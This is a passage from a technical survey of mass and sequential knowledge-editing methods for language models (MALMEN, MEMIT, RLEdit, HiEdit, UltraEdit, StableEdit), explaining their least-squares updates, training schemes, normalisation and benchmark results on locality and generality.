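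MALMEN learns a separate $\lambda$ for each edited matrix while it trains the editor. The training loss includes the KL divergence on unrelated inputs, so training can raise $\lambda$ if large updates change the model's outputs on those inputs too much.

Some penalty is necessary. BERT's second MLP matrix takes in vectors with 3,072 entries, but 512 FEVER edits supply only 512 keys, so $UU^\top$ has no inverse. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, training on BERT stopped with an error, and GPT-2 scored zero on edits, rephrasings and unrelated questions.

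### The same formula in MEMIT

The idea of treating an MLP matrix as a memory of keys and values came to MALMEN from ROME and MEMIT. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* assumes that training has already fitted the second MLP matrix to a large set of stored keys and values with the least possible squared error. MEMIT adds the new facts to this set and solves the problem again. The resulting weight change is

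$$\Delta = RK^\top(C_0 + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the desired and current outputs. $C_0$ summarises the keys that the matrix already stores. The formula is the same as MALMEN's except that $R$ replaces $D$ and $C_0$ replaces $\lambda I$.

Nobody knows which keys a model stored during training, so MEMIT estimates $C_0$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplies the estimate by a constant (15,000 for GPT-J). It therefore penalises changes most in the directions that ordinary text uses most. MALMEN penalises changes equally in every direction and relies on the editor's training for the rest of the protection.

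The two methods also find their targets differently. To make GPT-J complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball", MEMIT uses 25 steps of gradient descent to search for a vector that produces the new answer when added at the last token of "Michael Jordan". It places random text before the prompt so that the vector works in different contexts. It then spreads the change over the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, one layer at a time, and recomputes the keys after each. MEMIT repeats the search for every fact, while MALMEN gets the targets for a whole batch from one backward pass and the trained editor.

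Experiments with MEMIT and its relatives give some idea of how exact edits trade off against locality in real models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that raising the constant in front of $C_0$ steadily improves locality but lowers edit success and generality. ROME, which makes one edit at a time and hits its target exactly, generalised better than MEMIT for small numbers of edits, with slightly worse locality. But *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) extended ROME's exact edits to batches, as EMMET, and found that it performed much like MEMIT. Hitting the targets exactly may therefore do little harm when the method also protects stored keys, which MALMEN's formula doesn't do explicitly.

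### Splitting the training in two

A better way of combining updates would be of little use if the editor could not train on large batches. To get around the memory limit that stops standard training, Tan and colleagues cut the computation at the edited weights, between the model and the editor. One training step then works as follows:

1. The model processes the edits, and MALMEN stores each token's key and output gradient. The editor turns these into targets in small groups, without keeping any intermediate results. MALMEN solves for $S$ and applies it.
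2. The edited model processes rephrasings and unrelated inputs, again in small groups. Backpropagation stops at the edited matrices, where the gradients add up to one matrix $G$ per layer. $G$ has the same shape as the weights, however many edits there are.
3. MALMEN calculates from $G$ how the loss depends on each target $d_j$.
4. The stored pairs pass through the editor again, one group at a time. This time MALMEN keeps the intermediate results, but only until it has finished backpropagation for that group.

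The third step needs a formula, because MALMEN no longer has a continuous chain of stored results to follow. Write $A = UU^\top + \lambda I$. A small change $\mathrm{d}D$ in the targets changes the solution by $\mathrm{d}S = \mathrm{d}D\,U^\top A^{-1}$. The loss therefore changes by

$$\mathrm{tr}(G^\top \mathrm{d}S) = \mathrm{tr}\big((GA^{-1}U)^\top \mathrm{d}D\big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The gradient for all the targets is thus $GA^{-1}U$, and the gradient for a single target is $g_j = GA^{-1}u_j$. In the last step, MALMEN treats $g_j$ as a fixed vector and backpropagates the simple sum $\sum_j g_j \cdot d_j$ through the editor. By the chain rule, this gives the editor's parameters the same gradient as the full computation.

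MALMEN also trains the penalty $\lambda$, which requires a similar formula. Raising $\lambda$ slightly changes $S$ in the direction $-SA^{-1}$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $\lambda$ is $-\mathrm{tr}(G^\top SA^{-1})$.

The split involves no approximation, but it requires an extra forward pass through the editor and some storage for the keys and output gradients. For GPT-J, the stored vectors for all six edited matrices take up about half a megabyte per token at 32-bit precision. Tan and colleagues measured memory use on GPT-2 for batches of 32 to 8,192 edits. With the split, memory use grew slowly as the batches got larger, while the standard procedure soon ran out of memory.

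### Results up to 16,384 edits

MALMEN changes the second MLP matrix in each of the last six blocks of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J. MEND changes both MLP matrices in each of the last three blocks, so both methods edit six matrices. MALMEN also uses only the tokens at which the model outputs the answer, instead of every token in the question and answer. For the GPT models and T5-XL, the edits are true answers to zsRE questions, and the unrelated questions come from Natural Questions.

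The table gives the results for GPT-J with 8,192 edits, along with a variant that uses all the tokens.

| Tokens used | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens only | 99.7% | 92.8% | 25.1% | 4.4 |
| All tokens | 94.0% | 85.5% | 25.9% | 7.2 |

On BERT with 512 edits, using all tokens worked better (97.0% of edits succeeded, against 93.0%), so the ranking reverses in the larger test. The number of keys probably explains this. GPT-J's second MLP matrix takes 16,384-entry vectors as input, so it can match at most 16,384 independent keys to arbitrary targets. Thousands of full questions contain many more tokens than that, so the solution can't match them all exactly. At 16,384 edits, the largest batch in the study, even the answer tokens alone would exceed the limit if most answers have more than one token. MALMEN still scored well there,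 presumably because an edit counts as successful if the right token ranks first, even when the output misses its exact target.

The joint solution accounts for much of MALMEN's success, as the earlier comparison with plain summing showed. The choice of matrix to edit also matters, at least on BERT. With 512 edits, changing the first MLP matrix instead of the second brought BERT down to about 50%, which is chance level for true-or-false claims, but GPT-2 still reached 97.7%.

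Tan and colleagues found that MALMEN also outperformed MEMIT on GPT-J, although its accuracy on unrelated questions was less than 2 percentage points below that of the best method. The comparison favours MALMEN in one respect, because its editor had trained on other zsRE questions and their rephrasings, while MEMIT has no training phase in which to learn how zsRE questions vary.

For 16,384 edits on one A100 GPU, MALMEN took 12.25 hours including training, and MEMIT took 33.75 hours. MEMIT may be able to run faster than this. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEMIT took 7.4 hours for 10,000 edits on an A6000 GPU. At that rate, 16,384 edits would take about 12 hours, roughly as long as MALMEN took. MEMIT spends most of its time searching for the target vectors one by one, and these searches could run in parallel.

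### Accuracy and agreement on unrelated questions

The 25.1% on unrelated questions is low compared with the other scores because it measures accuracy, and GPT-J could answer few of these questions even before editing. Tan and colleagues give no figure for the unedited model. The nearest available baseline is in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, where unedited GPT-J answers 27.0% of the unrelated questions correctly. The two studies used different samples, so the difference of about 2 percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much editing lowered accuracy.

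Accuracy is a lenient test of locality here, as it was for BART, because about three quarters of the answers are wrong before any edit. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) object to it for this reason in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*. They retested MALMEN and MEMIT, counting instead how often the edited model gave the same answer to unrelated questions as the unedited one. They also kept only zsRE questions that the models had answered wrongly, and generated new rephrasings because they considered the original ones poor.

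The next table shows their results for 10,000 edits on GPT-J. In each cell, the first number comes from the usual scoring and the second from letting the model write the answer itself.

| Test | Method | Edits (%) | Rephrasings (%) | Unrelated answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | MALMEN | 98.5 / 96.8 | 79.1 / 59.4 | 81.4 / 16.6 |
| zsRE | MEMIT | 94.2 / 88.1 | 78.6 / 62.5 | 71.9 / 20.3 |
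| CounterFact | MALMEN | >99.9 / >99.9 | 26.4 / 26.4 | 21.6 / 13.8 |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 95.6 / 95.6 | 54.4 / 54.6 | 49.4 / 26.2 |

MALMEN still makes the edits very well, but its locality is much worse than a 2-point loss of accuracy suggests. When GPT-J generates its own answers after the zsRE edits, it repeats its earlier answer to only about one in six unrelated questions. Some of these changes may be harmless, since rewording the same answer presumably counts as a change. MALMEN did better on Llama-3-8B, where it kept 44.7% of the unrelated answers in the same test, while MEMIT kept 10.5%.

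On CounterFact, MALMEN's edits generalize to only about a quarter of the rephrasings, half as many as MEMIT's. This may be partly because the rephrasings often put an irrelevant sentence before the question, and MEMIT already adds random text before each prompt during its search. CounterFact's unrelated prompts are typically the same question about similar subjects, such as the position of another American football player. Their keys probably lie close to those of the edits, which would help explain why so few of the answers stay unchanged.

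General abilities held up better. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 57.0% to 54.0% with MALMEN and to 45.2% with MEMIT. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, MALMEN lost only 1 point, while MEMIT fell from 89.6% to 53.6%, close to chance. Wan and colleagues were promoting their own method, which beat both, but they ran MALMEN and MEMIT from the official code and had no obvious reason to favour one over the other.

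### Near misses and other limits

MALMEN's mistakes often come within a token or two of the right answer. Tan and colleagues list examples from T5-XL:

| Question | Right answer | Answer after editing |
|---|---|---|
| On what date did Kosmos 611 lift off? | 28 November 1973 | 28 September 1973 |
| Who's Jane Seymour's mother? (rephrasing) | Margery Wentworth | Margery Sehighworth |
| Who worked at SR Z class? (rephrasing) | Richard Maunsell | Richard Saricesell |
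| Where did they live in Sex and the City? (unrelated) | New York City | San York City |
| Where are the Spanish Steps located in Italy? (unrelated) | Rome | Naples |

The garbled names are easy to spot, but a user can't tell that the launch date or the city is wrong. These mistakes are consistent with how MALMEN works. Each answer token has its own key and target, so the solution can meet most of the targets for an answer and miss one.

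Such answers also raise the scores, because the main results appear to measure accuracy per token instead of per answer. "28 September 1973" would then earn credit for every token except the month. If each token of a three-token answer is right 92.8% of the time, and errors are independent, about 80% of answers are entirely right. For the edits themselves, at 99.7% per token, the difference is small.

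The computation in each training step still grows in proportion to the number of edits, although memory use barely grows. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that MALMEN does not teach the model the reverse of an edited fact. For example, teaching it the capital of France does not teach it which country Paris is the capital of.

MALMEN can apply thousands of corrections at once, but *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* notes that, like MEND and KnowledgeEditor, it learns to edit only one particular set of weights. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used MALMEN to apply 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in 400 successive batches, and its edit success at the end was 9.9%.

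## Edits that arrive one after another

Facts change at different times, so corrections to a deployed model rarely come as one batch. In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, each new batch changes the model produced by the earlier batches. If $W_{t-1}$ is the weights after $t-1$ batches, the next batch produces $W_t = W_{t-1} + \Delta W_t$.

MEND and MALMEN both train their editor on the gradients of one fixed model, with weights $W_0$. Only the first batch in a sequence is applied to that model. From the second batch on, the editor receives keys and output gradients from an edited model that it was not trained on. Edits change the keys that reach later blocks, and the output gradients change along with the model's predictions. Both can drift away from the scale of the fixed averages that MEND uses to normalise them.

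The training loss doesn't prepare the editor for a sequence either. It scores a single update to the original model, so it doesn't penalize erasing an earlier edit, and it barely penalizes side effects that are small in one update but add up over many. If each batch of edits changed 1% of the unrelated answers, independently of the other batches, less than 2% of those answers would stay the same throughout 400 batches.

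### A test with 8,000 facts

Li and colleagues measured the damage in the paper that introduced RLEdit. They applied 8,000 facts in 400 batches of 20, then tested the final model on every fact. The table gives their zsRE results on Llama-3-8B as percentages. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested the unedited model on their own sample of 8,000 questions. The times include training the editor.

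| Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 | – |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| MEND, retrained along the way | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.93 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.28 |
| MALMEN, retrained along the way | 12.2 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 9.43 |
| DAFNet | 22.0 | 11.2 | 32.2 | 8.24 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 81.5 | 29.1 | 6.18 |
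| RLEdit | 89.4 | 87.3 | 44.8 | 0.22 |

MEND's scores of zero are much worse than no editing, because the final model fails even on questions it could answer at the start. DAFNet, a 2024 editor network with an extra module that combines information across the facts in a sequence, does somewhat better. AlphaEdit, a formula-based relative of MEMIT, restricts each update to directions that leave the outputs for a set of protected keys unchanged.

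Retraining the editor on the edited model barely helped here. The caption of Li and colleagues' results says they retrained it for each new edit, but their description of the methods says every three batches. The times fit the second description better, since they allow roughly five minutes for each of about 133 retrainings, compared with about two hours for the original training. So the test shows that short retraining fails, but longer retraining might do better.

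On FEVER's true-or-false claims, MEND's scores with Gemma-2-9B, one of the other models, are much higher but still only about chance level (50.9% on edits and 50.8% on rephrasings). A model would also get about these scores by giving every claim the same verdict. MEND's 0.4% on unrelated claims is consistent with that behavior, provided most of those claims have the opposite label.

Near-zero scores on FEVER are also easy to misread. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gets 0.02% of these claims right before any edit, presumably because it doesn't answer with the dataset's labels. An editor has to teach it the label format as well as the verdicts.

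Whether MALMEN fails depends heavily on the setting. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 94.6% on the FEVER edits, almost the same as RLEdit. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.01% after 8,000 FEVER edits in batches of 20. But it scored 94.5% in a test by Gu and colleagues, after 20,000 edits in batches of 100. Their test involved half as many separate updates, which may explain part of the difference. On zsRE, however, MALMEN scored 0.2% in the same series of tests.

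### Training over a whole sequence

RLEdit keeps the editor network but trains it differently. Li and colleagues frame the task as reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions that change its surroundings and learns from rewards. The editor is the agent, and each weight change is an action. In each round of training, the editor makes a long sequence of edits without resetting the model in between, so it learns from gradients of models that already contain many edits.

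The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = -\Big(\sum_{i=t-k}^{t}\mu^{\,t-i}\big(L_{e,i} + c_{loc}\,L_{loc,i}\big) + \beta\,\|\Delta W_t\|^2\Big)$$

As in MEND, $L_{e,i}$ is the loss on a rephrasing of edit $i$, and $L_{loc,i}$ is the KL divergence on an unrelated input. The term with $i = t$ covers the current edit, and the earlier terms cover the previous $k = 10$ steps, so an update that damages recent edits lowers the reward. With $\mu = 0.95$, older edits count for less, and the oldest has a weight of about 0.6. The last term, with $\beta = 0.0001$, penalises large updates.

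RLEdit's pseudocode computes these losses on the model after the current update. It measures $L_{loc,i}$ against the original model, so this loss penalizes slow drift over hundreds of updates, even if no single update does much harm. However, $c_{loc}$ is only 0.6 to 0.8, while the corresponding weight in MEND's loss is 10.

At the end of the sequence, RLEdit adds up the rewards and adjusts the editor to increase the total. Every term in the reward is a differentiable function of the editor's output, so RLEdit can use ordinary backpropagation instead of the trial and error that reinforcement learning often needs to discover the effect of an action. The method is therefore closer to MEND's training than its name suggests, but it trains on a sequence of edits instead of one.

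In a test with 2,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, most of the benefit came from the sequence-level training. Removing it reduced edit success from 88.7% to 0.6%. Removing the terms for earlier edits left edit success almost unchanged at 88.6%, but lowered the score on rephrasings from 83.9% to 81.2%. Removing the penalty on large updates made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues also applied sequence training to two older editors, MEND and MALMEN, in sequences of 20 batches of 100 edits. They report average improvements across their measures of 22.89% for MEND and 51.86% for MALMEN. MALMEN's larger gain suggests that sequence training and the joint solution for each batch address different problems, since a sequence of batches needs both.

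In the 8,000-edit test, AlphaEdit took about 28 times as long per edit as RLEdit. RLEdit also did better in longer sequences. After 2,000 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit scored 94.5% on edited questions and RLEdit scored 88.7%. After 20,000 edits, RLEdit scored 91.4% and AlphaEdit 77.7%.

On CounterFact, however, RLEdit's edits carry over less well to rephrasings than AlphaEdit's. After 10,000 edits, both methods succeeded on about 80% of the edited prompts, but AlphaEdit scored 75.3% on rephrasings and RLEdit 62.3%. A prompt counts as a success as long as the new answer is more probable than the old one, so even a score of 50% can mean very little.

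RLEdit scores 44.8% on unrelated zsRE questions, higher than the unedited model's 38.6%. The score measures accuracy, so it can rise when editing teaches the model to answer in the short form the dataset expects.

### Choosing which matrices to change

RLEdit changes the same 12 matrices for every zsRE fact it edits in Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues argue that this does needless damage, since different facts may depend on different layers. In their method, HiEdit (April 2026), a small network picks half of the candidate matrices to edit for each fact. This network has 4.8 million parameters, about 3% as many as the editor.

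The selection network has its own reward:

$$r_{select} = r(\text{chosen matrices}) - r(\text{all matrices})$$

where $r$ is a reward like RLEdit's. It is positive only when changing half the matrices works better than changing all of them.

Wang and colleagues tested HiEdit on a harder schedule, with 8,000 facts edited one at a time. To measure how well early edits survive, they also scored the facts at the start of the sequence separately, averaging edit success and generality. The table gives the zsRE results in per cent.

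| Model | Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RLEdit | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RLEdit | 69.1 | 65.9 | 25.2 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HiEdit | 82.1 | 78.4 | 32.4 | 68.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that HiEdit improves on RLEdit by 8.48% on average. On Llama-3-8B, HiEdit hardly improves edit success, but it protects earlier edits and unrelated answers. One of the first facts in their sequence was that Bethlehem Steel built the USS Leedstown. After 2,000 edits with RLEdit, the model gave General Motors as the builder, whereas with HiEdit it still gave Bethlehem Steel after 20,000.

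Is the choice of matrices what matters, or just that there are fewer of them? Wang and colleagues compared HiEdit with random selection, but their table mixes two kinds of editor. The random versions use a MEND-style editor, while the figures for HiEdit match those of its MALMEN-style version. Their other results allow a fairer comparison, with MEND-style editors throughout:

| Matrices changed per edit (Llama-3-8B, zsRE) | Edited questions | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits |
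|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 (RLEdit) | 80.1% | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| 6 at random | 80.1% | 33.6% | 68.0% |
| 6 chosen by HiEdit | 83.6% | 41.8% | 73.7% |

Changing fewer matrices accounts for almost half of the gain on unrelated questions and early edits, and choosing them well accounts for the rest.

### UltraEdit drops the trained editor

Gu and colleagues went in the opposite direction with UltraEdit, which has no editor network and needs no training data. For each batch, usually 100 facts, it works as follows:

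1. The model runs forward and backward on each fact. UltraEdit stores the key $u_j$ and the output gradient $\delta_j$ at the answer.
2. It joins the two into one vector $z_j$ and updates a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for every entry, computed over all the facts in the sequence so far.
3. It normalises each vector, $(z_j - m)/s$, and splits the result into $\tilde u_j$ and $\tilde\delta_j$.
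4. It sets the target change for the layer's output to $d_j = -\eta\,\|\tilde u_j\|^2\,\tilde\delta_j$, with $\eta = 10^{-6}$.
5. It solves for one weight change with MALMEN's least-squares formula, using the original keys and a fixed penalty of $\lambda = 1$.

The mean needs no record of earlier facts. If $N$ facts have gone before and a new batch of $n$ has the average $\bar z$, then

$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{n}{N+n}\,(\bar z - m)$$

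A batch of 100 facts moves the mean 9% of the way towards the batch's average when it follows 1,000 facts, but only 0.5% of the way when it follows 20,000.

UltraEdit does nearly what MALMEN would do with an untrained editor, which outputs just the normalised vectors. The two differences are that UltraEdit scales each target by $\|\tilde u_j\|^2$ instead of MALMEN's $\tilde u_j \cdot u_j$, and that it keeps updating its statistics during the sequence. When Gu and colleagues used MALMEN's scaling in UltraEdit, average edit success on three models fell from 84.5% to 74.3%.

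UltraEdit has no network to train or store, so it needs less than a quarter of the GPU memory of earlier leading methods. Gu and colleagues report that it can edit a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

They compared it with RLEdit after 20,000 zsRE edits, using the same matrices for both methods. Each cell gives the percentage scores on edited questions, rephrasings and unrelated questions.

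| Model | No edits | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 27.2 / 26.4 / 27.3 | 73.3 / 68.9 / 22.0 | 78.0 / 72.4 / 27.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5 / 43.6 / 48.1 | 72.6 / 68.9 / 23.2 | 85.3 / 80.8 / 47.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.8 / 35.8 / 38.9 | 91.3 / 89.7 / 41.9 | 90.1 / 87.4 / 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 / 33.4 / 38.1 | 84.7 / 82.8 / 38.3 | 82.0 / 77.1 / 45.5 |

UltraEdit is better on unrelated questions with all four models. On the edits themselves, it scores clearly higher on Mistral and GPT-J and slightly lower on Llama and Qwen. These scores come from the usual token-by-token test, and UltraEdit's 90.1% on Llama drops to 52.9% when the model writes its own answers.

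Llama-3-8B also kept its general abilities after these edits, scoring close to the unedited model on film reviews, the MMLU exam, paraphrase detection and logical inference. Editing is less reliable with long texts. On Mistral, edit success fell from 92.9% with 500 long passages to 62.8% with 1,000, although the other three models showed no such drop.

### Two million edits

Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench to test longer sequences of edits. It contains about 2 million questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from facts in Wikidata. The table again shows percentage scores on edited questions, rephrasings and unrelated questions.

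| Model | No edits | 20,000 edits | 2 million edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 22.0 / 21.5 / 22.2 | 84.0 / 76.6 / 64.0 | 81.7 / 76.8 / 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 / 29.9 / 31.1 | 83.7 / 77.3 / 67.3 | 81.7 / 77.3 / 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 / 26.4 / 27.2 | 85.7 / 81.3 / 68.7 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0 / 25.2 / 26.4 | 79.0 / 71.5 / 64.1 | 80.7 / 75.8 / 76.0 |

Edit success stays around 80% after 2 million edits, which no editor in the earlier tests came near. But the scores on supposedly unrelated questions make this result hard to interpret. These scores would stay near their starting values of 22% to 31% if editing only protected what the model already knew, but they rise to more than 76%, within about a point of the scores on rephrasings of the edited facts.

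Much of the rise in the unrelated scores probably comes from the model learning what answers in this dataset usually look like. Overlap may also contribute, because if the unrelated questions come from the same pool of facts, 2 million edits may cover most of their answers. But the scores had already risen to between 64% and 69% after 20,000 edits, which cover only 1% of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues describe the zsRE version of the metric as accuracy over the tokens of the answer, and a model can predict some of those tokens without knowing the fact. If learning the usual form of answers also raises the scores on edited questions, 80% edit success doesn't mean that the model has stored 80% of 2 million facts.

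The models' general abilities at this point are also unknown. Gu and colleagues tested these abilities only up to 20,000 edits, and they say limited resources prevented further evaluation at larger scales, such as after 2 million edits.

### Why running statistics help

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call UltraEdit's method lifelong normalisation and argue that it also keeps RLEdit stable. When they removed it from UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN on Llama-3-8B, performance collapsed in all three.

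They also found that early edits can help later ones. When they ran the second half of a sequence alone, its edits succeeded less often than when they ran the first half before it. One would expect the reverse, since a new edit can interfere with any earlier one.

Their explanation starts from a component that the output gradients of different edits share. Take four edits whose output gradients are $(5, 1, 0)$, $(5, -1, 0)$, $(5, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, -1)$. All four share the first entry, and the other two entries are specific to each edit. The cosine similarity between $(5, 1, 0)$ and $(5, 0, 1)$ is 0.96, so the two updates push the layer's output in almost the same direction. Subtracting the mean of the four gradients, $(5, 0, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which are orthogonal. Without this step, the shared component would add up over thousands of updates and push the model steadily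 in one direction.

In a real sequence, the mean is unknown and moves as the model changes. Ma and colleagues treat the running statistics as an estimate that improves with each batch, and split each update into two parts. One part is specific to the batch and is bounded in size. The other comes from error in the estimated mean and shrinks as earlier edits supply more data for the estimate. Updates for unrelated facts therefore become close to orthogonal on average. Because the updates are bounded, the gradients change slowly, and the old statistics remain useful for the next batch.

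For this last step, the proof assumes that the change in the true mean shrinks faster than $1/t$ over the sequence. A bound on the size of each update only limits how far the mean moves in one step, so the theorem partly assumes the stability it is meant to explain.

Ma and colleagues can't observe the true mean, so they check that their running estimate settles down. But by the formula above, each batch moves that estimate by only a fraction $n/(N+n)$ of the difference, so the estimate would settle even if the true mean kept jumping around within a fixed range.

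Measurements of the updates themselves are better evidence. On GPT-J, the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed near zero with normalisation and moved far from zero without it. On Llama-3-8B, UltraEdit's updates stayed bounded in size, while AlphaEdit's kept growing.

Tests that remove the normalisation altogether can't separate the benefit of stability from that of a suitable scale. In Gu and colleagues' version, average edit success fell from 84.5% to 36.15%, which is exactly the average for the three models before any editing. Ma and colleagues' test on Mistral had a similar result, with 39.13% after editing and 39.14% before. The edits left the models almost unchanged instead of making them collapse, most likely because raw output gradients are tiny and a step size of $10^{-6}$ suits only normalised ones. A larger step size might have restored some of the edits.

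When Gu and colleagues stopped updating the normalisation statistics during the sequence, edit success fell to 1.1% and the score on unrelated questions fell to 0.07%, far below the unedited models. Frozen statistics may also explain why MEND and MALMEN fail even though they too normalise their inputs. MEND's statistics come only from the original model, while an editor trained over sequences, like RLEdit's, also learns from models that have already been edited many times.

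Ma and colleagues used their analysis to improve UltraEdit. Their version, StableEdit, first makes 2,000 practice edits to get good statistics, and it also corrects for correlations between the entries of the output gradient. On 20,000 UltraEditBench edits to Llama-3-8B, it raised edit success from 85.7% to 88.9% and the score on rephrasings from 81.3% to 85.5%. Practice edits from a medical dataset worked about as well as edits from the target dataset, which supports the idea that they mainly calibrate the statistics. StableEdit also edits different matrices than UltraEdit does and uses a larger penalty $\lambda$, which may explain some of the gain.

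### What a learned editor still adds

UltraEdit is strong evidence that a learned editor adds little when edits arrive in long sequences. It needs no training data, and it matches or beats RLEdit on most models. In Ma and colleagues' timing, it takes about 0.07 seconds per edit, a third of RLEdit's time. Their theorem still holds when a small network transforms the normalised gradients, as long as small changes in the network's input produce only small changes in its output, so normalisation and the least-squares step could provide the stability with or without the network.

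A learned editor can also make things worse. In Gu and colleagues' test with 20,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, MALMEN scored 0.2% using a network trained on the original model, while UltraEdit scored 90.1% without a trained network. RLEdit trains on sequences of edits and usually avoids this failure, but it scored zero on FEVER with Qwen2.5-7B, and Li and colleagues report that training often fails to converge when updates are very frequent.

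Some failures may be due to the experimental set-up. Gu and colleagues report 14.3% for RLEdit on FEVER with GPT-J, while Ma and colleagues report 97.3% in a test of the same size.

The best evidence in favour of learning is generality. RLEdit trains on rephrasings, which UltraEdit never uses, and it scores higher than UltraEdit on them, by 5.7 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.3 with Llama-3-8B. It also reproduces long passages more closely with both models, but fails badly at this with Mistral.

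HiEdit suggests that learning could also be used to decide where to edit. UltraEdit changes a fixed list of matrices for every fact, so a selection network could in principle work with it too. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether learned selection would still help once running normalisation keeps the updates stable. For now, the trained network seems to add a few points of generality on some models, but it needs a training set and a separate training run for each model, and it usually scores lower on unrelated questions.

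## What a high edit-success score leaves out

Edit success measures how often a model correctly answers one question and its rephrasings. A model can get nearly all of these right and still give the new answer to questions where that answer is wrong, miss obvious consequences of the new fact, or add something false after the correct answer. Making many edits can also weaken skills unrelated to the edited facts.

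### Edits that spread too far or not far enough

After MEND edited T5-small to output Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, the model also output his name for the vice president. Drawdown would not reflect this mistake, because the model's answer before the edit, "Yadier Benjamin Ramos", was also wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues list more cases from T5-large. In each of them, the model answered the edited question itself correctly after the edit.

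| New fact | Other question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opel makes the Astra | What car company makes the Golf? | Volkswagen AG | Opel |
| Opel makes the Astra | What car company makes the F-150? | Ford | Opel |
| Opel makes the Astra | What car company makes the Mustang? | Ford | Ford |
| Michael Jackson recorded Thriller | What band recorded Back in Black? | AC/DC | Michael Jackson |
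| Skidmore, Owings & Merrill designed the Burj Khalifa | What firm did the Burj Khalifa? | Jumeirah Group | Jumeirah Group |

It is hard to predict which related facts an edit will change. After one edit, the model still attributed the Mustang to Ford but attributed the F-150 to Opel. The Burj Khalifa edit had the opposite fault, failing to reach a rewording of the same question. It carried over to "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not to the shorter wording, though that wording is clumsy enough that a person might misread it too.

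Mitchell and colleagues attribute the overreach to the training data. The unrelated input in each training step is chosen at random, so it almost never concerns a similar subject, such as another car or another politician, and the editor gets little training in telling them apart. They suggest training on harder examples.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both ROME and the CounterFact dataset, which measures this kind of overreach directly. Each of the dataset's 21,919 false facts comes with prompts about nearby subjects that share the original, true answer. If the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, these neighbours are other physicists. The table gives results for one edit at a time, as the percentage of prompts on which the new answer is more probable than the true one or, for neighbours, the reverse.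 The 10,000-edit test was scored the same way.

| Model | Editor | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
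| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

MEND almost always changed the answer to the edited prompt, but on GPT-2 XL it also halved the share of neighbouring prompts for which the model kept the true answer. The edit was also weaker on rephrasings, where the new answer was on average only 12 percentage points more probable than the true one, compared with 71 points on the exact prompt.

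The standard MEND editor was trained on Wikitext continuations, which may explain its poor result on rephrasings. Training it on CounterFact fixed that problem but made the results on neighbouring prompts much worse, with the false answer more probable than the true one on more than 94% of them. The editor seems to have learned to give the new answer to any prompt of the same form, whoever the subject is.

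A single edit can both fail to carry over to other prompts about its subject and change what the model generates about other people. After MEND changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model gave medicine as his area of expertise when prompted directly, but still generated text in which he worked with the physicist Henri Becquerel to discover the neutron. The edited model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine and specializing in the immune system.

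None of this is visible on zsRE. An editor trained on that dataset and applied to the same GPT-2 XL scored 99.4% on edited questions and 99.3% on rephrasings. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 24.2% before editing and 24.1% after. Meng and colleagues point out that zsRE draws its unrelated questions from a huge range of facts, while damage is most likely in facts closely related to the edited one.

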